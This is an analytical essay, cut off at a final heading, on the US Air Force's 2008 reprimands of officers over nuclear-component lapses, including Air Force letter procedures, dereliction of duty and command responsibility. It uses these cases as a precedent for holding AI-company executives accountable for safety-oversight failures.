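# Holding AI executives accountable for safety-oversight failures that break no law: the precedent of the US Air Force's nuclear reprimands

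## The Air Force's nuclear reprimands of 2008

In September 2008 the US Air Force disciplined fifteen senior officers for poor oversight of nuclear-missile parts. Its leaders accused none of them of intentional wrongdoing. The case bears on whether anyone may sanction the people in charge of AI developers for poor safety oversight when they have broken no law. AI developers here are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Air Force decided that it could sanction its officers on such grounds, but the penalties were milder than they sounded in the headlines, and two of the six generals disciplined kept the commands they had supervised badly.

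Military officers serve in a chain of command, the line of superiors that runs from a unit up to the president, each with authority over those below. They are also subject to the Uniform Code of Military Justice (UCMJ), the US statute that defines military offences and sets out how to try them. But a superior can censure an officer in writing without a trial, and superiors censured all fifteen officers this way.

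### A shipment and a flight

The parts were four nose-cone assemblies for the Minuteman III, the Air Force's land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Each assembly arms and fuses a nuclear warhead and is classified, though it contains no explosives or fissile material. In March 2005 an Air Force base in Wyoming sent the four to a depot at Hill Air Force Base in Utah for storage, according to a Defense Department fact sheet reprinted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gates Case* (2008). The containers were mislabeled and went to the unclassified warehouse. The rules required the person receiving them to open them and check the contents, but that person marked them as helicopter batteries without opening them.

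Taiwan ordered helicopter batteries in June 2006, and on 1 August the depot shipped it the four assemblies instead. The handling of the error was in some ways worse than the error itself. In January 2007 the Taiwanese army complained that it had not received its batteries, and gave enough detail for American staff to work out what it had received, but nobody did. A paper copy of the complaint went by post to the depot in Utah, which never answered. In July two American supply centers arranged a credit for Taiwan and authorized disposal of the items without knowing what they were. In November one of the centers closed the file.

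The parts came to light in March 2008 only because Taiwan told the Americans that it could not dispose of them and asked what to do instead. Taiwan's military had held them for about 17 months by then, and no American inspection or audit had helped find them. China, which opposes US arms sales to Taiwan, protested to Washington, according to CBS News' *8 Generals Disciplined For Nuke Mistake*.

While the assemblies were in Taiwan, the Air Force had a more alarming failure at home. On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber carried six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew thought the missiles were inert. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), produced by a panel under the retired general Larry Welch, traced the error to a change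 of plan. Minot's munitions staff had decided to replace one of the two pylons (racks of six missiles that hang under a bomber's wings) chosen for the flight, but their daily work documents still listed the original. The team that opened the storage building took the original, which still had its warheads. Procedure required that team and then three more groups to verify the payloads, but all four checks failed.

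A crew at Barksdale that did follow the procedure found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin said at a 2008 hearing that nobody had missed them for over 36 hours (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008).

Standards had been slipping for a long time. Crews had once marked racks of inert missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but at Minot they had come to use one sheet of paper stuck somewhere on the rack. Welch's panel noted that the Defense Department had received credible reports of declining attention to nuclear work for at least a decade and had made few lasting changes in response.

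The Air Force removed seven leaders over the flight, including a wing commander. Its generals told a Senate hearing in February 2008 that the root cause lay in leadership and discipline at unit level, among a small group of airmen. In a statement for the same hearing, Senator John Warner questioned whether the service had placed accountability where it belonged. He noted that the Air Force's own investigation called the flight an isolated incident but also described a long-term loss of discipline, and those two conclusions are hard to reconcile. The Taiwan error surfaced five weeks after the hearing.

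### Admiral Donald's inquiry

On 25 March 2008, the day the assemblies got back to Utah, Defense Secretary Robert Gates appointed Admiral Kirkland Donald to investigate what had happened. Donald ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, so this time someone from outside the Air Force led the inquiry. Donald (2008) states in *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* that the inquiry was administrative. Twenty investigators, with support staff and people from naval intelligence and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, visited bases, read records, interviewed staff, watched people work and ran mock shipments. They finished in under two months.

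The immediate cause was that the Air Force and the Defense Logistics Agency, the Pentagon's supply arm, had used the ordinary supply system to track classified missile parts and had then not followed its rules. Investigators repeatedly found the same weakness elsewhere. They learned that the same depot had received a fifth assembly about a year after the first four, and that it was in unclassified storage under the stock number of a different battery. They concluded that the Air Force could not say exactly how many of these assemblies it had.

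Donald saw three systemic problems behind this. First, authority over nuclear weapons was fragmented. When the team asked who was responsible for keeping the ICBM in working order, the four commands involved disagreed. Second, the missile units were poor at examining themselves, and fixed each fault an inspector found without asking why such faults kept recurring. Two units at Hill told the team that they had done nothing in response to the Minot flight because nobody had given them any report on it. Third, nuclear expertise had declined. Of 22 commanders and vice commanders in the relevant operational, engineering and maintenance units, only half had a background in missiles.

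Donald's test for who should be held accountable was broad. It covered officers who had created the conditions for the error, failed to recognise them, or failed to act to correct them. An officer could meet it without having handled the shipment or heard of it. Donald held that certain officers should answer for longstanding, systemic problems in their own areas of responsibility that they had failed to identify or correct.

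It seems unfair to blame particular people for not taking charge if nobody was clearly in charge. Donald acknowledged that no single authority was responsible for all of the Air Force's nuclear weapons, so he concentrated on officers who held significant responsibilities in at least one of the overlapping chains of command. That is a reasonable but limited answer. Lewis, in *Donald Report*, announced that the website Arms Control Wonk had obtained a redacted copy of Donald's report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the chapter on accountability is blank in the public version, so outsiders cannot check whether his approach was fair to each officer.

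### Gates and the two resignations

Gates presented the findings to the press on 5 June 2008. In the transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Secretary Gates from the Pentagon* (2008), he begins by conceding that the investigation had found no risk to public health and safety, no risk to the nuclear deterrent, and no evidence that anyone had compromised the parts while they were abroad. His complaint was about the state of the oversight and did not depend on the lapse having done any damage.

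Gates said that many of the problems behind both incidents "have been known or should have been known". He was blaming not only leaders who knew of a weakness and left it alone but also leaders who did not know, because finding out was their job. Each had a responsibility to identify the deficiencies and correct them or, where a fix lay beyond their authority, to alert their superiors. Gates added that Donald had identified these deficiencies in just a few weeks.

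Gates still had to decide how high up to assign responsibility. Donald had identified a substantial number of generals and colonels for possible discipline, but Gates thought punishing them would not be enough to address the broader decline. So Secretary Michael Wynne, the Air Force's top civilian, and General T. Michael Moseley, its chief of staff and top officer, resigned at Gates's request, according to *Air Force Disciplines 15 Senior Officers in Nuclear Nose Cone Fiasco* (Garamone, 2008). Gates gave four reasons: the leadership had lost focus on its most sensitive mission, it had let standards degrade, it had paid more attention only after two internationally sensitive incidents, and even then it was Gates who ordered a thorough investigation.

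The resignations are probably the weakest part of the precedent, because outsiders cannot tell whether the nuclear failures were Gates's only motive. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that he had clashed repeatedly with both men over issues unrelated to nuclear weapons. When a reporter raised some of those disputes at the briefing, Gates replied that he had based the decision entirely on Donald's report. That may be true, but a defense secretary who already wanted new Air Force leaders would have found the report very convenient. The letters that followed in September are better evidence, because each ties a particular officer to a particular failing.

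### The letters

Gates left the individual cases to the Air Force's new leaders, acting secretary Michael Donley and chief of staff General Norton Schwartz. He wanted to know whether each officer deserved discipline, what kind, and whether the officer could help fix the problems.

In mid-July Donley appointed a three-member advisory panel to review every case and recommend what to do. Thomas Moorman, a retired general and former vice chief of staff of the Air Force, chaired it. The other members were Martin Faga, a former assistant secretary of the Air Force for space and later chief executive of MITRE Corporation, and General Stephen Lorenz, who was still serving as head of the Air Education and Training Command. All three had held senior Air Force posts, which was slightly awkward because a report had faulted the service for being bad at criticising itself. Donley took the opposite view,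 describing self-policing as the mark of a strong institution.

The panel advised Donley and Schwartz, who made the decisions. They withheld the generals' names until each general had had a chance to comment on the case or add information, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Senior leaders held accountable for nuclear enterprise missteps*. Schwartz then spoke to each of the six in person or by video link.

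They announced the results on 25 September. Schwartz said the officers were good people with distinguished careers, but that as leaders with a duty to oversee nuclear work they "did not do enough". The Air Force's three grades of written censure are, from most to least severe, letters of reprimand, admonishment and counseling. The table is based on the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force takes action against officers for Donald Report Deficiencies*.

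| General and the post at issue | Letter | Failing cited | Stayed or retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lt. Gen. Kevin Sullivan, head of logistics at Air Force headquarters; earlier commander of the Ogden Air Logistics Center at Hill | Reprimand | Left gaps in logistics policy and known systemic problems in ICBM supply uncorrected; weak oversight of maintenance and parts control at Ogden | Requested retirement |
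| Lt. Gen. Michael Hamel, commander of the Space and Missile Systems Center | Admonishment | Did not use his authority over ICBM upkeep effectively; let faults in engineering support recur | Had already requested retirement |
| Maj. Gen. Roger Burg, commander of Twentieth Air Force, which runs the ICBM bases | Admonishment | Weak oversight of ICBM upkeep; did not find and fix faults in how the bases shipped and received sensitive parts | Stayed in command |
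| Maj. Gen. Kathleen Close, commander of the Ogden Air Logistics Center | Admonishment | Weak oversight of maintenance, engineering and parts control; missed systemic weaknesses in the supply chain; did too little about known faults | Stayed in command |
| Brig. Gen. Francis Bruno, director of logistics at Air Force Materiel Command | Admonishment | Did not find and fix weaknesses in ICBM logistics; did too little about known faults at the logistics centers | Had already requested retirement |
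| Brig. Gen. Arthur Cameron, commander of the 309th Maintenance Wing | Admonishment | Did not find and fix faults in maintenance work on sensitive parts, or keep proper control of the parts; did too little about known discrepancies | Had moved to another post at the normal end of his tour |

Every failing in the table is an omission. In four of the six cases (Sullivan, Close, Bruno and Cameron), the general's failings included not doing enough about problems that someone had already identified. That was easier for the Air Force to argue than the kind of failing Gates had spoken of, in which leaders "should have" known something.

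Nine colonels also received letters for weak command oversight. Five were reprimands, three were admonishments and one was a letter of counseling. Three of the nine colonels lost their commands. The letter of counseling, the mildest of the nine letters, went to a colonel whose unit had no part in the Taiwan shipment, for failing to find and correct the unit's poor control of missile parts. Donley and Schwartz were prepared to censure an officer for a weakness that had not yet led to any known accident.

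The Army disciplined two of its own generals, who had run the military's 26 shipping centers at the Defense Logistics Agency. That brought the total to 17 officers, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force, Army officers punished for nuclear lapse*. An Army spokesman said that neither general was directly responsible for the shipping error, but that they had not fully corrected supply problems identified earlier. They received "memorandums of concern", which rank below a reprimand.

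Donley called the actions administrative but warned that they could affect an officer's chances of command, promotion and retiring at the same rank. Reprimands are typically career-ending, according to Government Executive's *Air Force disciplines 15 officers in nuclear mishap*. The effects of the lesser letters are harder to assess. CBS News reported that some disciplinary letters stay on an officer's record for only a year or two but can still block promotion to a higher general's rank or appointment to a higher command. Ike Skelton, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, called the actions regrettable but necessary.

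### Keeping Burg and Close

Burg ran the missile bases and Close ran the center that maintained the missiles, so they held two of the posts closest to the problems. Donley and Schwartz kept both generals in command, saying that they needed them to restore proper stewardship of the ICBM force and that both had already begun corrections. Donley added that once it was clear how serious the situation was, the officers who were staying had played a critical part in regaining control of the upkeep of nuclear equipment.

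There is a decent argument for this. Donald had just reported that the Air Force was short of leaders who understood missiles, and dismissing two experienced ones would have made the shortage worse. But the argument is uncomfortable, because it makes experts' jobs safer as their expertise becomes scarcer. An organisation that has let its expertise run down can then claim that it cannot spare the people who were in charge.

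In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Acting Secretary Donley and Gen. Schwartz* (2008), a reporter pointed out that everything Schwartz had said in the officers' favour was equally true of Moseley, who also had a strong record and no direct involvement, and whom Gates had nonetheless wanted gone. The reporter asked why these officers were not held to the same standard. "They have been," Schwartz said. The reporter objected that none of them was leaving because of it. Schwartz repeated that they had been held accountable, and said that some of the sanctions were significantly more serious than others.

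Another reporter asked what confidence the public could have in the officers who were staying. Schwartz said that they had unique skills and were "on notice", and that if they abused that trust it would take "about a millisecond to react". A later question was whether losing so many senior officers at once would make it harder to turn the nuclear mission around. Schwartz called it a question of balance. He and Donley had looked first at what each officer had done or failed to do, and then at what that officer could contribute to the recovery.

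The first reporter was largely right about the generals. None of the six lost a command, and two of the three who were retiring had already asked to. Three colonels did lose their commands, but they appeared only in the written details, which Schwartz declined to go through on camera. The letters could still have more serious consequences than the briefing suggested. Sullivan, the only general with a reprimand, retired on 1 November 2008 as a major general, one grade below the rank he had held, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General Kevin J. Sullivan*. That biography gives no reason for the drop, but Donley had said that retirement rank was one of the things at stake, so the reprimand is the most likely explanation.

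The admonished generals who stayed on did better. Cameron moved to Air Force headquarters, where he planned more than $23 billion a year of logistics spending, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Brigadier General Arthur B. Cameron III*. He retired in 2009 with his rank intact, according to Military Times. When Close handed over command of Ogden in mid-2009, her superior praised her focus on the nuclear enterprise at the ceremony, Hensley (2009) reported in *Brig. Gen. Busch assumes command of Ogden Air Logistics Center*. Speakers at change-of-command ceremonies rarely criticize the outgoing commander, so the praise is weak evidence that keeping her was the right call. Burg commanded the missile force for almost two more years, until July 2010, then retired after 32 years of service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alston Takes Command of 20th Air Force*.

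## What a military reprimand is, and whether an offence had been committed

Sullivan's reprimand and the other five generals' admonishments were administrative actions, which a military superior takes under personnel rules without a trial or a conviction. An officer loses no money or rank from the letter itself, but the consequences can be large when promotion boards and retirement officials later read it.

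The Department of the Air Force's instruction *Adverse Administrative Actions* (2022), last amended in July 2025, sets out the current rules. A June 2005 edition, which the U.S. Air Force (2014) later replaced, governed the 2008 letters, so some details may have differed for those officers.

### From a talk to a trial

The mildest measure is a conversation in which a superior counsels an officer, which the superior can also record on a form. Three kinds of letter are more severe. A letter of counseling is for shortcomings that are "not necessarily criminal or illegal" but could harm someone's work. A letter of admonishment is for a first offence, or for behaviour that counseling did not fix. A letter of reprimand is a stronger official censure. The instruction classes all three as corrective and disciplinary but "not punitive".

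The letters fall below the level of legal punishment, which starts with nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 of the UCMJ. This allows a commander to punish a minor offence without a trial, for example by taking part of the offender's pay. An officer can normally refuse it and demand a court-martial, the military's criminal trial, but nobody can refuse a letter. A commander can also impose a reprimand as a punishment under Article 15, and that kind of reprimand does require an offence. Donley described the 2008 actions as administrative, so they were not reprimands of this kind.

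Relief from command, the removal of an officer from a command post, usually follows a superior's loss of confidence, which nobody has to prove in court. Certain top officers serve at the pleasure of the president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Some members of Congress have complained that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave too little justification for removing generals and blocking promotions. In 2026 the armed services committees of both houses approved bills that would make the Pentagon notify Congress in writing within five days of removing certain generals early. A service secretary can also sign a letter of censure, another administrative rebuke, whose weight comes from the signer's office.

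The table shows what each measure leads to for an officer under current rules.

| Measure | Trial? | Do promotion boards see it? | Does it force a review of retirement grade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of counseling | No | Only if it follows a substantiated finding from a documented investigation | Not by itself |
| Letter of admonishment | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Letter of reprimand | No | Yes | Yes |
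| Relief from command for cause | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| Nonjudicial punishment | Only if the officer demands one | Yes | Yes |
| Court-martial conviction | Yes | Yes, permanently | Yes |

### How an officer gets a letter

Only a supervisor or someone in the officer's current chain of command can issue an officer a reprimand. The standard of proof is a preponderance of the evidence, which means the superior must find it more likely than not that the facts are as alleged. A court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The letter must state what the officer did or failed to do, with incidents and dates, but it need not cite any regulation or any article of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

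The officer normally has three duty days to reply. The superior considers the reply and informs the officer of the final decision within another three duty days. So the person who makes the accusation also rules on the defence. The written reply stays on record with the letter, but neither side's evidence does, so a promotion board years later may read an accusation and a denial with no evidence for either.

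A reprimand goes into three files. The first is the unfavorable information file, which commanders can consult, and a reprimand normally stays there for two years. The second is the officer selection record, which promotion boards read. A reprimand stays there for ten years, or permanently if the conduct was serious enough for a court-martial to impose a punitive discharge and more than a year's confinement. The third is the officer's master personnel record, where a reprimand stays permanently. Admonishments also go into the second and third files, and a commander may add them to the first.

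A few special rules apply to generals. One central office holds the only copy of a general's unfavorable information file, and commanders must send all adverse information about generals to the service's inspector general. The ten years can end early for a general once the Senate has considered the information and still confirmed the officer for promotion.

Commanders cannot rescind a reprimand or an admonishment once it is in an officer's file. To have it removed, the officer has to apply to the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records, a civilian panel, and prove an error or injustice. The board's *Record of Proceedings* in a reserve captain's case shows that an officer can succeed. His commander had reprimanded him in November 2022, accusing him of undermining leadership, among other things, and citing incidents going back two years. The captain complained up the chain of command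 and lost, because his superiors presumed that the commander had acted lawfully. But when the reserve command's lawyers reviewed the letter for the board, they found the allegations vague and the evidence insufficient. They also pointed out that his performance reports for much of the same period were good. All three board members voted to remove the reprimand in July 2024, some 19 months after it was issued and five months before it was due to leave his unfavorable information file.

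This procedure is awkward to apply to oversight failures. A general who lets a supply system decay for two years fails through omissions, such as not asking a question, and these are hard to cite as specific incidents with dates. In 2008 the Air Force published short summaries of the six generals' failings but not the letters, so outsiders can't tell whether the letters were specific enough to withstand a challenge like the captain's.

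### What a letter costs

The obvious harm is to an officer's chances of promotion. Two years before the nose-cone letters, the Department of Defense's *General and Flag Officer Boards* (2006) relayed a new legal requirement that boards choosing generals and admirals receive credible adverse information about the candidates. In 2021 the U.S. Air Force announced that boards for the rank of major and above would also receive it, and that commanders could no longer keep it from them. Even after a board has selected an officer, the law lets the defense secretary or a service secretary delay the promotion over credible adverse information, initially for six months, according to the Congressional Research Service.

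People disagree about how often a letter ends a career. Brian Kelly, then the Air Force's personnel chief, said in 2021 that talk of a "one-mistake Air Force" was wrong, because boards and senators forgive a mistake that does not point to a character flaw if the rest of the record is strong. The captain's military defence lawyer thought a reprimand had a strong potential to end a career, and Government Executive reported much the same about the 2008 reprimands. Both sides had reasons to favour the view they took. Few colonels become generals even with a clean record, so a board can pass over an officer with a letter without deciding that the letter was disqualifying.

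A less obvious effect of a reprimand is that it can lower the grade at which an officer retires. Under US law, officers retire in the highest permanent grade in which they served "satisfactorily", and the service secretary or a delegate decides what counts as satisfactory. The rules require a formal review if the officer has received a reprimand since their last promotion.

The Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records' *Record of Proceedings* in one lieutenant colonel's case shows how a reprimand can affect an officer's retirement grade. He was reprimanded in January 2016, after an investigation found that he had touched members of a chaplain's office without their consent. A commander ordered the letter kept out of his selection record, so promotion boards would not see it. In 2021 a second investigation substantiated similar complaints. Because of the reprimand and the two sets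 of findings, his grade had to be reviewed before he retired in 2023. The reviewers had to weigh the nature and length of the improper conduct, its effect on the military, the quality of his service, past cases and the views of his commanders. They decided unanimously that his nine years of service as a lieutenant colonel had not been satisfactory, and he retired as a major.

His lawyer argued that this would cost him more than $780 a month and over $300,000 across an average lifetime. These are an advocate's figures and the board did not rule on them, but the arithmetic holds together:

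- $780 a month is $9,360 a year, so $300,000 is about 32 years of lost pension.
- The standard military pension is 2.5 percent of basic pay for each year of service. He had just over 20 years, which earns about half of basic pay. A pension gap of $780 a month therefore implies a gap of about $1,560 a month between the basic pay of the two ranks.

Military pensions rise with prices, so the total is roughly $300,000 in today's money if he lives that long. That is a serious penalty to follow from a letter that imposed no fine. But his case involved personal misconduct, and reviewers might well be gentler with an officer who had only supervised badly.

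The Air Force's choice between a reprimand and an admonishment therefore matters, because an admonishment does not by itself force a review of an officer's retirement grade. Neither does relief from command. The results after 2008 fit this pattern. Sullivan was reprimanded and retired one grade lower, while Cameron was admonished and kept his rank. Unlike Cameron, however, Sullivan was a lieutenant general, and could then keep his third star in retirement only if the defense secretary certified that his service in that grade had been satisfactory. Today's rules also require a review after any substantiated adverse finding from an official investigation, whatever letter follows. If Donald's conclusions about individual officers counted as such findings, the admonished generals' grades would also be open to review under these rules.

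### Hegseth's changes to adverse records

The July 2025 amendment to the Air Force instruction only deleted a chapter on collecting demographic data. A bigger change may come from an order that Hegseth gave on 30 September 2025, in a set of memorandums that opens with the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025) ("Department of War" has been the Defense Department's secondary name since that month). Hegseth gave officials 45 days to revise the policy on adverse information. The revision had to make preponderance of the evidence the minimum standard, reinforce the ten-year rule, and stop boards from considering the same information at successive promotions, "except as required by law".

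In a speech that day, Hegseth said that leaders with "forgivable, earnest or minor infractions" should not carry them "in perpetuity" (ABC News, 2025). The Air Force already used the preponderance standard and the ten-year rule. Few colonels or generals have much more than ten years left to serve, so for them ten years is close to perpetuity. Limiting repeated consideration would help them more, since an officer passed over once could face the next board without the letter. The exception could remove much of that benefit, because the U.S. Code requires the services to give promotion boards credible adverse information for the grades it covers, and a memorandum cannot override a statute.

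The deadline fell in mid-November 2025. The Air Force instruction in circulation in December still had the July text. In a case filed in 2025 with the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records, personnel officials cited the ten-year rule as a reason not to change an officer's record.

Under another of the September memorandums, investigators must treat a complaint as non-credible if it arrives more than a year after the event, unless there is compelling new evidence. Poor oversight often takes longer than that to discover. The Americans learned where the nose cones were about 19 months after shipping them, although that discovery would surely have counted as new evidence. Hegseth also promised to end a "zero-defect command culture", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth announces series of War Department reforms in sweeping speech*. In 2008 Schwartz had taken nearly the opposite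 position, saying there was "no room for error" for the generals who were staying.

### Dereliction of duty

Military law makes some careless supervision a crime, so the 2008 officers may have committed an offence under the UCMJ, and nobody in the Air Force said they had not.

Article 92 of the UCMJ covers disobeying orders and regulations, and it also covers dereliction of duty. The Manual for Courts-Martial, the presidential order that spells out military offences, breaks dereliction into three elements:

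1. The person had certain duties.
2. The person knew of those duties, or reasonably should have known.
3. The person was derelict in performing them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

Neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Culpable inefficiency is poor performance without a reasonable excuse. Neither requires intent, and the basic offence does not require that harm resulted. The maximum penalty for dereliction through neglect is three months' confinement and the loss of two-thirds of pay for three months, which is light by the standards of criminal law. The manual exempts honest ineptitude, such as that of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify.

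A prosecutor could have made a reasonable case against some of the generals. Each held a post with oversight duties, and four had done too little about known faults that a reasonably prudent commander would have followed up. Schwartz's complaint that the officers "did not do enough" is very close to an accusation of neglect.

The commands' disagreement over who was responsible for the ICBM would also have made it hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a given general had a particular duty and should have known it. Gates's complaint that problems "should have been known" would not have proved this, because the second element concerns knowledge of the duty, and a general can know the duty and still miss the problem. The prosecutor would then have had to show that missing it was careless, even though inspectors and several previous commanders had missed it too.

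The 2008 statements do not settle whether an offence had been committed. Schwartz said nobody was accused of intentional wrongdoing, which excludes wilful dereliction under Article 92 but not dereliction through neglect. In the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, Donley referred to "breaches of trust that have occurred on their watch". The word "administrative" describes the procedure, not the conduct. No reporter asked whether lawyers had looked for an offence, and neither man said that they had looked and found none.

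The use of a letter doesn't show whether an offence was committed either, because Air Force superiors also use letters for alleged crimes. The lieutenant colonel was reprimanded in 2016 for allegedly violating Article 134, which covers conduct harmful to good order and discipline. In another case, the *Record of Proceedings* of the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records describes an April 2024 reprimand for alleged violations of three UCMJ articles, including the one on conduct unbecoming an officer. A superior may prefer a letter because the evidence would not convince a court, because a trial would be slow and public, or because the officer is still useful. The last reason plainly influenced Donley and Schwartz when they decided who would stay in command.

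The Air Force did not need a crime to act against a poor performer. Its *Administrative Discharge Procedures for Commissioned Officers* (2000) listed substandard performance of duty as a ground for discharging an officer, separately from misconduct. So Donley and Schwartz could have censured all six generals even if they were certain none had broken the law.

In 2008 the Air Force sanctioned these officers without charging them with an offence or proving one, which does not mean they had committed none. This distinction matters for AI executives, the people who run AI developers or their main functions. An officer who neglects an assigned duty may be committing a crime under Article 92, so a letter of reprimand can be a lenient substitute for a charge. No general equivalent of Article 92 applies to an executive who supervises safety testing carelessly, so a reprimand from the board would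 not spare that person a trial.

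## Answering for oversight without personal wrongdoing

Donley and Schwartz censured fifteen officers without naming an offence. In the U.S. Department of Defense transcript, Schwartz justified this by saying the officers had fallen short in their "leadership responsibilities for nuclear oversight". A company board that wanted to sanction an AI executive who had broken no law would also need a ground other than an offence.

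### What a leader answers for

Leadership responsibility is the duty of a person in charge to answer for the state of what they supervise, even if they did nothing wrong themselves. Answering means explaining that state to a superior and accepting the superior's judgment, which can include removal from the post. Under US joint doctrine, which covers all the services, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for the mission.

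Military writers often state this duty broadly. Battema (2012), then a lieutenant colonel at the Air War College, wrote in his research paper *Accountability* that an officer who says "I assume command" takes on full accountability for the unit's successes and failures. On that view, a commander answers for any failure in the unit, however well he led it.

Schwartz made a narrower complaint, faulting the officers for their own omissions. An officer who had done everything a superior could reasonably expect would therefore have had a defence. Schwartz never said how much an officer had to do, beyond referring to "the highest standards of precision and reliability".

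It matters which version a sanction relies on. It is reasonable to ask every leader for an explanation when something goes wrong, but much harder to justify taking a post or part of a pension from someone who did all they could.

### Blame, causation and liability

Moral blame concerns a person's choices and character. Schwartz could consistently call the officers good people, as he did, because a decent, hard-working general may still run an area badly. Blame can also fall on people who supervise nobody. The B-52's radar navigator had no relevant oversight role, but was required to check all twelve missiles before take-off and looked at only one, on the pylon that carried no warheads.

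A leader can also be answerable for poor oversight without having caused the harm. The Air Force did not require causation in 2008, as its letter to the colonel whose unit had no part in the shipment shows. A leader's omissions may well help create the conditions for an error, but it is usually impossible to show that one more inspection would have caught a particular mistake.

Vicarious liability is a rule of civil law that makes an employer pay for harm an employee wrongfully causes at work, however carefully the employer supervised. It exists largely to compensate victims, and a company usually pays. Leadership responsibility can apply without a victim, and the penalty falls on the leader's own career. Battema's broad version of leadership responsibility still closely resembles vicarious liability, because careful supervision is no excuse under either.

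### Command responsibility for war crimes

The closest legal doctrine is command responsibility, under which a military commander can be held criminally responsible for subordinates' war crimes. The best-known case is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took over Japan's forces in the Philippines in October 1944, days before the American invasion. Japanese troops then killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. An American military commission tried Yamashita in late 1945 for failing to control his men. The charge did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known of them, and his defence was that the fighting had cut his communications.

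The US military commission that tried General Tomoyuki Yamashita held that a commander who makes no effective attempt to discover and control widespread atrocities can be criminally liable, and it sentenced Yamashita to death. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand in February 1946, ruling on the commission's authority and not on the evidence. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had done their best to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops and were now condemning him for losing it.

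Later law is more careful about when a commander can be convicted. Under the Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, the commander must have had effective control of the troops, must have known or should have known of their crimes, and must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures against those crimes. The statute drops "should have known" for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

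Gates's remark that the nuclear problems "should have been known" resembles the law of command responsibility, but that law requires that subordinates committed crimes, and a conviction can mean life in prison. The generals received disciplinary letters after their subordinates mislabeled and misplaced items. The civilian rule is still relevant because AI executives are civilians. Holding them to what they "should have known" applies a duty to find out that international criminal law reserves for military commanders. That may be acceptable when the only penalty is losing a job, but it needs to be justified.

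### Four conditions

Neither Donley nor Schwartz published a test for deciding who should answer. Judging by the reasons that officials and investigators gave, four conditions seem to matter:

- **Area:** the officer had an assigned area. Donley said that he and Schwartz started from the units Donald had found deficient and worked from there to the people responsible for them.
- **Authority:** the officer could correct the problem, or could at least take it to a superior who could.
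- **Warnings:** signs of the problem were available. Donald cited an Air Force study from 1998, a RAND study from 2004 and an Air Force audit from 2005 that had raised similar weaknesses.
- **Time:** the officer had held the post long enough to find the problem and act.

Authority and warnings have close counterparts in the Rome Statute. Time has the weakest support of the four, because no official in 2008 stated it as a rule. We can infer it only from how the Air Force treated particular people. The commanders involved in the Minot flight are the best test, because some of them had only just arrived.

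### The Minot commanders

In October 2007 General John Corley, the new head of Air Combat Command, relieved three colonels over the flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine identified them as Bruce Emig, Cynthia Lundell and Todd Westhauser. A fourth colonel, Robert Wheeler, kept his command. The times in the table come from Battema and from DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*.

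| Colonel | Post | Time in command before the flight | What went wrong or right there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emig | 5th Bomb Wing, Minot | 87 days | Staff sent out the wrong pylon | Relieved |
| Lundell | 5th Maintenance Group, Minot | Under three months | Munitions staff ignored their own printed schedule | Relieved |
| Westhauser | 2nd Operations Group, Barksdale | About 14 months | The bomber's crew did not check all the missiles | Relieved |
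| Wheeler | 2nd Bomb Wing, Barksdale | 34 days | The crew came from this wing, but so did the staff who found the warheads | Kept |

Emig had an area and the authority to run it, so the doubts are about whether he had warning of the problems and time to fix them. Major General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated the flight for Air Combat Command, wrote in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (2007) that Emig and Lundell were just beginning to learn the quality of their units. Both had visited the weapons storage area and taken part in a nuclear exercise that August, and Raaberg found "nothing remarkable" in their leadership. Senator Bill Nelson pointed out at the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that Minot's inspection reports had usually been favourable.

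There were warnings lower in the chain of command. Quality reports going back to January 2007 and staff testimony showed that the weapons-handling section was in disrepair. An experienced supervisor had told leaders that he doubted his replacement could do the job, but they had not found anyone better. Emig may never have heard about either problem.

Raaberg kept separate lists of people he suspected of dereliction of duty and people he thought should lose their posts because their superiors had lost confidence in them. The Air Force masked the names on both, so the public cannot tell which list, if any, Emig was on. On the known facts, relieving him of command is hard to justify by Schwartz's standard, which was not having done enough, but it fits Battema's broad version, in which the wing's failure is sufficient.

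Wheeler's case makes this look worse. If he kept his command because he had held it for only 34 days, the Air Force must have drawn a line between 34 and 87 days, and nobody is known to have proposed one. Lieutenant General Robert Elder, who then commanded the Eighth Air Force, gave Battema a different reason, which was that Wheeler's people had caught the error, handled it properly and reported it quickly. But Wheeler had had as little time to train them as to train the bomber's crew, and Raaberg found that nuclear skills among Barksdale's crews had atrophied. It is odd to credit Wheeler for his staff's good work after 34 days but not to excuse a commander of 87 days for the failings of staff he had inherited.

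The Air Force's decision at Barksdale to relieve Westhauser rather than Wheeler is easier to defend than its decision at Minot to relieve two officers who had had little time to act. Westhauser had led the crews for over a year, while Wheeler had just become his superior.

### Elder, Keys and the missing tier

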